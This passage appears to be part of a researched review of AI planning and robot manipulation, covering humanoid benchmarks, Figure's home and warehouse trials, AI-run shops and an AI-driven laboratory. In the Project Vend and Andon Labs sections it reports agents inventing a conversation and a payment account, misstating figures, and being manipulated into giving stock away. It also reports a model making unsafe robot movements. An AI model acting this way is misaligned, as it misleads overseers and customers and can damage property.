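The team had first tried a cheaper arrangement, in which the trained policy controlled the robot most of the time and Astra stepped in after a failure. Astra had solved every short recovery task in exploratory tests, with some oversight from the researchers. But the combined system showed no gain that they could attribute to Astra's interventions. On two tasks that involve attaching parts, it scored zero in all eight attempts, because control went back to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

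### A humanoid with five practice runs

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) is a more standardised test of practice. The company, which compares AI models, had tried language models on physical robot arms a month earlier. The newer test uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, a head camera and two three-fingered hands.

For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts in different scenes. It keeps only the notes and code it has written, then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. In the piano task, for instance, the melody changes, so a model can't succeed by replaying an earlier performance.

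| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The tasks varied widely in difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model also succeeded in every attempt at walking the robot to its destination without moving a package. If those walks all count as full successes, these four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 full successes.

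No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, across all models, left only five dishes in the rack. Neither chore needs an elaborate plan, and the dishwasher task involves just one dish. GPT-6.2 Astra could add two numbers and set the beads correctly, but it couldn't move a sock from a chair into the washing machine. The perfect score at fitting the part shows that contact alone doesn't explain these failures. Soft cloth and awkward racks may be harder to handle than a rigid part in a predictable place, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

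### On physical robots

In the real world, giving the model ten times as many attempts carries risk. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their official tests on real hardware because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports more complete trials on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra received written information about the robot and, in some cases, advice on the task, but no demonstrations. Each attempt normally had a one-hour limit. A person stood by with an emergency stop and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

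| Type of task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The numbers are small, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance. The instructions for inserting a plug are about as simple as those for placing an object, so the difficulty is most likely in the movement.

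Sometimes Astra needed only a better view to complete a task. When one of the robots had to put a flower in a vase, its wrist camera showed only the stem. Astra moved a second arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth of the vase, and then inserted the flower. Looking into the vase was a derived subgoal, because the task implied it but no one had listed it as a step. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulation, but their prompt had recommended using the idle arm's camera, so their example is weaker evidence that Astra can derive this subgoal without being told.

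Hardware also limited performance. Both attempts to collect flowers ended when the robot's torso overheated. On a humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run working out what to do, and one attempt at moving an object took more than an hour. With a pair of dexterous hands, it failed at all three grasps it tried. After a person wrote grasping routines for it, it succeeded in three out of three.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a system from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology. It gives Astra a small library of ready-made skills for a physical Unitree G1 robot, including walking to a place, picking up and placing objects, and opening drawers. The division of labour resembles SayCan's, but Astra also has a lasting memory of the room. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra uses the robot's images and laser scans to build a simulated copy.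 During a task, Astra can then refer to objects that the robot's camera no longer shows.

In one task, a user said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and also asked for a bad carton to be thrown out. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, which Astra found in its stored images. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw the carton away. In another task, the robot gathered coffee bags on a kitchen island and threw out spoiled milk and juice.

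Both requests required several trips and a sensible choice of steps, so HomeBody is a good example of planning on a physical robot. The recorded demonstrations show that the system can do these tasks, but Huh and colleagues don't give success rates, so it is unclear how often it fails.

### Is planning or movement the tighter limit?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* that combined Astra in different ways with a copy of π0.5 that the researchers had trained on RoboDojo demonstrations.

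| Arrangement | Success on RoboDojo | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra checks and corrects π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, with a prepared package | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra with a package, correcting π0.5's movements | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Subgoals from Astra didn't help π0.5, but having Astra correct its movements almost quadrupled its success rate. This suggests that movement limited π0.5 more than planning did on these tasks, but it isn't conclusive. A policy trained on whole tasks may not respond well to separate subgoals, as Liang and colleagues found with BEHAVIOR. Checking each movement also lets Astra reconsider the next step, so part of the improvement may come from better planning.

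The failures with laundry, dishes and plugs also suggest that carrying out the steps is harder than planning them, because the steps are easy to list. The mahjong task suggests the same, since choosing the right tile wasn't enough.

The best evidence that planning is the limit comes from navigation tasks. With a prepared package and extra steps, Astra followed ordinary navigation instructions successfully about 90% of the time. On LHPR-VLN, a benchmark that requires reaching a series of destinations, its success rate was the lowest of the twelve benchmarks in the study, and extra steps helped only a little. In some attempts it got stuck on the way to an intermediate destination, lost track of its plan and wandered around. Since Astra steers a robot well when instructions are shorter, steering can't be the main obstacle.

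Keeping track of earlier steps was also a problem in RoboDojo. In one attempt, Astra put a laptop away and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, nearly completing the task. It then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off, and ran out of steps before it could hang them up again.

The same researchers built a simulated apartment to see what happens without demonstrations or pauses. Astra received requests such as making breakfast, and the simulation kept running while it worked out what to do. Several failures involved the state of the home as much as the robot's hands:

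- It opened the refrigerator to put milk away, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes.
- While reaching for bacon, it held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked the other. When it let go to reach in, the door swung shut.
- It decided correctly to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but by the time it had done so, the egg was charred.

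In the second case, Astra chose the right subgoals, opening the door and taking the bacon, but didn't work out where the robot had to stand. Planning and movement overlap here because a complete plan has to account for the robot's body. These examples come from a few runs that the researchers selected as representative, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

On balance, movement limits the newest models more than planning does on short tasks, especially those with soft objects or precise fits. Planning matters more as tasks get longer. The difficulty is mostly in updating the plan as the room changes, and writing a reasonable list of steps for a familiar chore is now easier.

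Running GPT-6 Astra on LongAct, where the simulator handles the movements, would be a good way to check this. If it finished about two-thirds of the tasks, as people do, most of its remaining trouble with household chores would come from movement. If it scored near GPT-5's 16%, better movement alone would not make it a reliable household robot.

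## What have robots done in real homes and workplaces?

Most of the evidence from real homes and workplaces comes from the companies that build the robots or from their customers. In 2026 they showed humanoid robots emptying a dishwasher, making beds in unfamiliar homes and sorting packages for days at a time. Emptying a dishwasher takes a series of steps that depend on each other, sorting packages repeats one short cycle, and folding laundry in many homes requires adapting one skill to new surroundings. The dishwasher run is the closest of these to long-horizon planning, but it has the least data.

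| Case | What it mostly tests | Amount of evidence | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 and a dishwasher, January 2026 | Dependent steps | One video | Figure |
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes, September 2026 | Chores with several parts, all of which must succeed | 420 attempts | Figure |
| Package sorting, May 2026 | A short cycle, repeated | More than 80,000 packages | Figure, with live video |
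| BMW factory pilot, 2025 | A short cycle, repeated | More than 90,000 parts | BMW |
| ACT-2, July 2026 | One skill in many places | 785 attempts | Sunday Robotics |

### A dishwasher in four minutes

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, introduced Helix 02 in January 2026. The system controls the whole robot, including the legs and fingers, from cameras, touch sensors and joint readings. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three parts that run at different speeds:

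- System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and puts behaviours in order, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. It passes its choices on as numbers instead of sentences.
- System 1 combines those numbers with the sensor readings and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second.
- System 0 keeps the robot balanced as it follows the targets, and updates its commands 1,000 times a second. It learned in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human motion.

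System 2 is therefore the high-level planner, while the other two share the work of a low-level policy.

In the demonstration, the robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away in cabinets across the kitchen, reloads the machine and starts it. This takes four minutes and 61 actions, with no resets or human intervention. With both hands full, the robot pushes a drawer shut with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Many actions depend on earlier ones. For instance, a bowl left on the rack could get in the way when the robot loads the next dishes.

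Figure describes the run as fully autonomous, but doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often the robot failed. Viewers of the video therefore can't tell whether the robot succeeds 4% or 90% of the time. If each action were 95% reliable, the robot would complete all 61 steps about 4% of the time, as calculated earlier, and Figure would need about 23 attempts on average to record one complete run. At four minutes each, that would take about an hour and a half of filming, plus the time to reset the kitchen. Nothing indicates that Figure made the video this way.

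极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports that Figure trained Helix 02 on data from the places where the robot would later work. This also gave the robot an advantage over one in an unfamiliar kitchen, and it may have learned the order of the 61 actions from that data. If so, the run is good evidence that a robot can carry out a long sequence it has learned, but weak evidence that it can plan one itself.

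In May, Figure showed two Helix 02 robots tidying a bedroom and making the bed in under two minutes. They coordinated by watching each other, without a shared planner or any messages, according to Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад*. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* counts "thousands of consecutive correct decisions" in the sequence. The number is that high because the policy produces new commands many times a second, most of them small adjustments to a movement already under way. At 200 a second, even a ten-second walk across the room would contain 2,000 commands, so the count is a poor measure of planning.

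### Three chores in thirty homes

Figure published the failures as well as the successes of its next system, Helix 2.5, which it announced on 17 September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested the system on three chores there. The table takes its counts from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean forum post that copied them from Figure's chart, and its time limits from Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

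| Chore | Condition for success | Time limit | Without pretraining on human behaviour | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13–15 toys in a basket | 1 min per toy | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 min per towel | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 min per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
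| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the version without pretraining, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.)

A folded towel that didn't reach the basket counted as a failure. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and also counted as a failure. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels or messed up the bed, without copying a fixed arrangement.

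Figure first trained a base model on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. It then trained a separate version for each chore on data collected in other places, and kept each version fixed across all 30 homes. An AI model and then a human reviewer checked that none of the test toys, towels or bedding appeared in the chore data. The homes and objects were therefore new to the robot, but it had already trained on the chores. As 极客公园 points out, the robot didn't work out for itself how to make a bed after hearing an instruction. The test shows how well a robot can carry out a known procedure in a new room. This is a different ability from the one π0.7 lacked when it tried the air-fryer task without coaching.

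The chores also appear in Index, but Figure reports that none makes up more than 1.9% of it. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that more than 86,000 people contribute each week through a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, one day's recordings total about 50,000 hours, and a chore that made up 1.9% of them would account for nearly 1,000 hours.

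The two columns of results come from a well-controlled experiment in which both versions had the same architecture, chore data and evaluation, and differed only in pretraining. However, the version without Index started from random weights, which is a weak baseline. Helix 02, like many robot policies, started from a vision-language model already trained on other data. The experiment shows that pretraining on Index is far better than no pretraining, but not how it compares with other kinds of pretraining.

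### What a 56% success rate means

A moderate improvement on each object can produce a large improvement on the whole chore. Suppose a living room has 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance of success with each one. If it tidies the whole room 40% of the time, its success rate per toy is about 94%, since 0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4. Without pretraining, the per-toy rate is about 81%. An eightfold rise in tidy rooms, from 7 to 56, therefore requires a gain of 13 percentage points per toy. For towels, the implied success rate rises from 54% to 89% each. To tidy nine rooms out of ten, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.25% of toys.

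This calculation treats the toys as separate problems, which is largely true. A toy left under the sofa doesn't affect the next one, so tidying the room is closer to fourteen short tasks judged together as one pass or fail than to the dishwasher run. The steps in making a bed depend more on each other, because pulling one side of the duvet can drag the other side out of place. Figure reports that the robot sometimes backed away to find a better position, or walked round the bed to correct a fold.

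The published videos also show smaller recoveries. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one in which the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. The whole job took about a minute and a half, although a person handed over the basket. In another video, four towels took more than five minutes.

Tony Zhao, co-founder of the rival company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that a robot that fails 183 of 420 attempts isn't reliable. Zhao sells a competing home robot, but his criticism is fair. A household can't rely on a machine that leaves almost half its chores undone, particularly if someone has to check which ones it finished.

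Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing its success rate. But he took the rate as evidence that systems that learn by imitation can't generalise, because in his view a system that generalises should work in a new place every time. That definition combines a robot's overall reliability with its ability to handle new places. A robot that fails 44% of the time in unfamiliar homes might fail just as often in a home it trained in, in which case the unfamiliar surroundings aren't the problem. Testing the same policy in both kinds of home would show whether unfamiliar surroundings make it fail more often.

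The closest available evidence favours Figure. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 used half as much data for the chore and, in the new homes, matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy that Figure had trained and tested in the same place. But Figure made this comparison itself, and it covers only one chore and involves two different models.

Figure also thinks it can raise the 56% by training on more Index data. It trained four models on increasing amounts, the largest eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting the next movement fell steadily with each doubling. Figure used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most, and missed by 0.54% of the total change. But it measured this error on recordings and hasn't shown that chore completion improves in step with it, so the robot could still get stuck on the same awkward toy.

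The homes may have been easier than most. The reporter for 极客公园 found that they still looked like thirty well-lit show homes. Gulf News adds that a robot in daily use would have to cope with children, pets, stairs, fragile objects and hot appliances. It also says that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results.

### Sorting packages for days

Figure's package-sorting run began as a response to Scott Walter, who works for an investment fund. He wrote in May 2026 that humanoids would have limited usefulness until they could last an eight-hour shift at a human pace. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied that his robots already did so every day, and the company broadcast a shift live the next day.

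Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) describes a robot that finds the barcode on a package, picks the package up and places it on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Figure's CEO, Brett Adcock, says people take about three seconds per package. Money.bg counted 230 packages in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds.

Figure continued the test after the eight hours were over. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* gives a total that works out to about 2.9 seconds per package, so the robots hardly slowed down. The robots took turns, and Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports Figure's claim that a robot can reset itself when it gets stuck, or leave for maintenance while another takes its place.

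This is almost exactly the parcel job in the example at the start. If the robots had mishandled 1% of the packages in those 64 hours, they would have made about 800 errors, and the run would have looked much the same. A robot with the same error rate per action would fail a 61-action chore almost half the time.

The robots made mistakes. Near the start, one let a box through the wrong way up. In Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, an expert named Howard points to other packages with the barcode on the wrong side and one that a robot knocked off the belt. She also notes that work in a real logistics centre is much more varied and includes dealing with exceptions.

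The setting removed some of that work. According to techAU, the belt ran in a loop inside Figure's own building, so the same packages kept coming back down the chute. Figure had already shown the same task in an hour-long video almost a year earlier. The long run is good evidence of endurance and of a robot's ability to keep pace with a person at one narrow job, but it adds little evidence about planning.

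### A factory job at BMW

In 2025, BMW used the robot Figure 02 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to fetch sheet-metal parts and position them for welding. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, BMW reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over ten months and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

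That comes to about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, for roughly six hours per working day. These totals are more persuasive than a demonstration in Figure's own building because BMW, the customer, reported them and intended to sell the cars that the parts went into. But they don't include how many parts the robot dropped or misplaced, or how often a worker had to help.

BMW also adapted the factory to the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage. Such changes are normal in industry, but a household is unlikely to make them.

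In April, Fortune (2025) found that the partnership was much more modest than Adcock's comments and the company's videos had suggested. Until sometime in March, a Figure robot at the plant had operated only during off-hours.

Working long hours in a factory is not new for robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, excludes the large majority of them from its review of autonomous robots because they follow scripted routines or have remote operators. The Figure robots differ from those machines in how they choose their movements, which lets them handle a crumpled mailing bag or a part at a slightly different angle.

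### One skill in many places

Sunday Robotics reports a much higher success rate than Figure. In July 2026, it claimed that ACT-2, the model behind its home robot Memo, folded laundry in new homes with 99.1% success. 极客公园 (GeekPark) reports 778 successes in 785 autonomous attempts.

Each ACT-2 attempt involved a single garment, whereas each of Figure's involved four towels that also had to end up in a basket. A robot with ACT-2's success rate would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62% for towels, which makes the gap slightly smaller. Differences between the tests may explain some of the remaining gap. For instance, a walking humanoid has more ways to fail than a robot that stands at a table, and the two companies may disagree on what counts as properly folded.

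At a success rate of 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold a load of twenty without a failure about 84% of the time. This may be good enough for laundry. A household that folds twenty garments a week would find a badly folded one every five or six weeks, and could fold it again. The same rate would be much less acceptable in the dishwasher run, which takes 61 actions. The robot would finish only 58% of the time, and a single failure can flood the kitchen or block the door.

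Sunday's ACT-2 result suggests that robots can reliably perform at least one difficult learned skill with soft material, folding laundry, outside the laboratory. The result doesn't extend to deciding that the laundry needs folding, finding it and putting it away, which would make folding part of a longer task.

### When people are doing some of the work

A remote operator can make a robot look far more capable than it is. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and talked to guests. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* reports that operators controlled some of the robots' actions, which Tesla didn't explain during the event. The robots responded sensibly to unexpected requests, but the audience couldn't tell how many of those responses came from a person.

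Figure faced the same suspicion over its package sorting. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported that not everyone believed the stream was fully real. In Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*, Adcock replies that a robot turning left for packages sometimes lifts its left hand out of the way, and that viewers would see this on every such turn. A learned policy would plausibly repeat this motion, but so might a person with a habit. Tech Times reports that each robot does all its computing on board. This claim is easier to test, because an outside inspector could disconnect one robot from the network and see whether it kept working.

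Other companies are open about using operators. The Norwegian-American company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot, at $20,000 for early buyers or $499 a month. According to Market Business News, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This is a sensible way to sell an unfinished robot, because the customer gets the dishwasher emptied whether or not the expert takes over. But researchers need to know how often the expert took over to judge what NEO can do alone. Letting an operator see into a home also raises questions about what the robot records and who keeps the recordings.

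Selective footage can make a robot look more autonomous than it is, even when no operator is involved. Figure released about four hours of video of Helix 2.5, far more than a typical promotional film. But that averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, and even the quick living-room run took a minute and a half. The video can therefore show only some of the attempts, and the published counts are better evidence than the clips. HomeBody's recorded demonstrations have the same limitation, since they came without success rates.

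In the 30 homes, people also helped in a less obvious way, by choosing the three chores in advance and giving each its own version of the model. The robot didn't have to make the decisions a household robot would face all day, such as noticing that a room is untidy, deciding whether to make the bed first, or stopping because what looked like a toy is a sleeping cat.

These arguments resurfaced in November 2026, when Elon Musk told a conference that many humanoid demonstrations were staged and used preprogrammed movements. Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* reports that his example was a robot that can pick up an apple from a table but fails if someone moves the table. On 23 November, Adcock posted a 41-second video in which a person moves the table and a Figure robot walks to its new position and picks up the apple. The robot handles Musk's example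 quite well, but the video shows a single attempt that the company chose to publish, at a task with about three steps.

Musk said a Tesla demonstration could follow in a month or two, and estimated that Optimus might manage more complex household tasks in 12 to 18 months. 1X planned to start deliveries in the US in 2026 and in other markets from 2027. Delivery dates and the number of robots in homes don't indicate how many chores the robots finish without help.

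### Tests with other people's rules

For each task, Epoch AI's review assesses the best-performing robot on its success rate, its speed relative to a person, its cost and how well it copes with new places and objects. By these measures, Helix 2.5 has strong evidence of transfer to new places and objects, a middling success rate and little published evidence about cost. The Spartanburg robot, by contrast, has done months of useful work, but in a single place.

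The household event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 interrupted the chores with a delivery, a condition that a company might not choose for its own test. An interruption forces a robot to leave a task half done, deal with something else and return to a scene that may have changed. None of Figure's three chores required this. The event also halved the weighting after human intervention, so a robot could still earn points, whereas Figure counted any safety intervention as a complete failure.

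## Can AI systems pursue physical projects over days and weeks?

Figure's robots sorted packages for days, but a package they handled in the first hour had no effect on the last one. In a shop, by contrast, ordering too much on Monday leaves less money to spend on Friday. Language models have run small shops for months, directed six rounds of laboratory experiments and plotted two drives on Mars. People or specialised machines did all the handling, so these projects test planning over long periods but not handling, the difficulty that holds robots back most.

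### A refrigerator in an office

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

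The agent chose the products, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, talk to customers through the office messaging system, and ask Andon Labs, which charged by the hour, to do physical work such as restocking. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow, and looked them up later.

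Some of the agent's subgoals were sensible. When an employee asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When another suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a pre-order service. But the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

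The clearest planning failure was that the agent worked out a better discount policy but couldn't stick to it. It had been offering Anthropic employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

A long run also gives rare failures time to appear. A failure that happens once a month would almost never show up in a ten-minute household test. On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what triggered this.

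### Why the second version did better

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it had a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

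Anthropic also made the agent follow procedures. Before quoting a price or delivery time for a new product, it had to research both. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic, and Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. Both the procedure and the inventory system gave the model the relevant fact when it had to decide, whereas in the first phase it had to think of looking it up.

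Adding a second agent as chief executive worked less well. This manager set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. One of its messages set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and understated the remaining gap by $63.55. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

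Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. A language model can easily break a goal into numerical targets, but refusing the individual requests that undermined those targets was hard.

The model, tools and instructions all changed between phases, so comparing the phases can't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

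People still had to correct and supervise the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such deals. The shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted a false claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive, which the project's overseers had to reverse. It could not make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase.

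Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a similar machine manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The profits in Anthropic's offices therefore depended partly on customers mostly acting in good faith.

### A shop with a lease and staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the company told the agent to create a physical shop, spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. The agent chose the name, the logo, the interior design and the stock, and it hired two employees. Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, which the agent sometimes struggled with.

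The agent didn't schedule anyone for opening day. It noticed in time to contact its new employees, and it recovered from the mistake only because one of them was willing to come in at the last minute.

After five months, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) put the remaining budget at a little over $60,000, revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of the AI model at another $20,000. These figures can't include everything. If the revenue went back into the account, the shop had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at the $7,500 a month reported in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) comes to $37,500. Rent and AI costs together would leave only about $2,500 for furnishings, stock and wages. Andon Labs pays the employees, so the real loss is probably well above the $40,000 missing from the account. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3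 Employees and $100,000* has the shop down $62,000 after four months. That figure may include costs paid from elsewhere, or it may confuse money lost with money left.)

Some of the loss reflects the agent's poor decisions, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But average revenue of $4,000 a month was barely half the rent, and the founders hadn't expected the shop to be lucrative. A person with the same premises and budget might have lost money too. Without a comparison to a human manager in that position, the result is stronger evidence of the agent's particular mistakes than of its overall ability as a manager.

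*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that failed to enforce its own attendance policy. The agent had written the policy months earlier and then lost track of it, and one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually asked the agent to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. The agent then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The agent could apply the stored policy when told to look for it, but nothing prompted it to do so when the employee arrived late.

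Reports differ on how lenient the agent had been. Stan describes months of escalating warnings and extra training for this employee, whereas etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning. Entrepreneur reports that the agent also approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, welcomed its kindness to employees but pointed to other tests in which more ruthless models made more money. If that pattern holds here, the leniency and the losses may be connected, and a more profitable version might treat employees worse.

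### Eggs without a stove

The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, which was a harder test of ordering because food spoils. The café's agent, Mona, at first ran on Google's Gemini. A member of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona applied for permits, advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and hired them.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an AI agent running a café. In the first week, the agent ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It then ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

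A symbolic planner with an accurate list of the café's equipment would have immediately rejected the plan to cook eggs, because the café had nothing to cook them on. The language model had probably learned that cooking eggs requires such equipment, but it didn't check the plan against the actual kitchen. Its only information about the kitchen came from what people told it and what it had recorded.

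Ynet (2026) reports that the agent spent about $38,000 in its first months and took in about $9,000. Futurism puts the original budget at $21,000, so Andon Labs presumably added money. The company later switched the agent to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which monitored the finances more closely and began to cut the excessive orders. This suggests the choice of model matters a good deal, though the new model also took over a business with months of recorded mistakes.

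Andon Labs' newer *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives agents even more freedom by having them invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses it lists had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Most appear to be online services, so they test how well models choose a business more than how well they run a physical one.

### Thirty-six thousand mixtures in six rounds

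An automated laboratory gives a model a much easier kind of project, because every attempt produces a number. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced one in February 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell components and chemicals, without living cells. The aim was to find cheaper mixtures, and each round worked as follows:

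1. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures and sent the designs to Ginkgo's laboratory.
2. Machines combined the liquids, kept them at the right temperature and measured how strongly they glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter sample contains more of it.
3. GPT-5 analysed the measurements, formed hypotheses about what had helped, and designed the next batch.

*GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%* reports that the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six rounds. The work took six months and cut the cost of the reaction components to $422 per gram of protein, from a previous best of $698 according to SynBioBeta. The two companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the yield per litre also rose by 27%.

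This is the best outcome of any project here, but it involved fewer dependent steps than 36,000 experiments might suggest. The mixtures in one batch don't depend on each other, and a bad one wastes only a few drops of liquid. Only the six rounds build on one another, and they averaged a month each. The model had thousands of clear results to learn from before each new decision, while a shopkeeper who sets a bad price may only see that a book hasn't sold.

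It is also hard to say how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed, because even a simple search method would probably find some improvement after testing 36,000 mixtures. Giving a standard statistical optimiser the same number of experiments would help to settle this. The savings are for only one benchmark protein, and other proteins may need different mixtures.

People chose the goal and the protein. gu-log's light-hearted commentary *GPT-5 Becomes a Lab Scientist* (2026) points out that they also carried the reagents and loaded the plates. R&D World describes human intervention as minimal, which may be accurate, but a count of blocked machines and corrected designs over the six months would be much more informative.

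### Two drives on Mars

A shop can refund a customer and a laboratory can repeat an experiment, but nobody is on Mars to free a stuck rover. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009, and efforts to free it failed. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so engineers can't steer a rover in real time. They normally plan a route from images and send the rover a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

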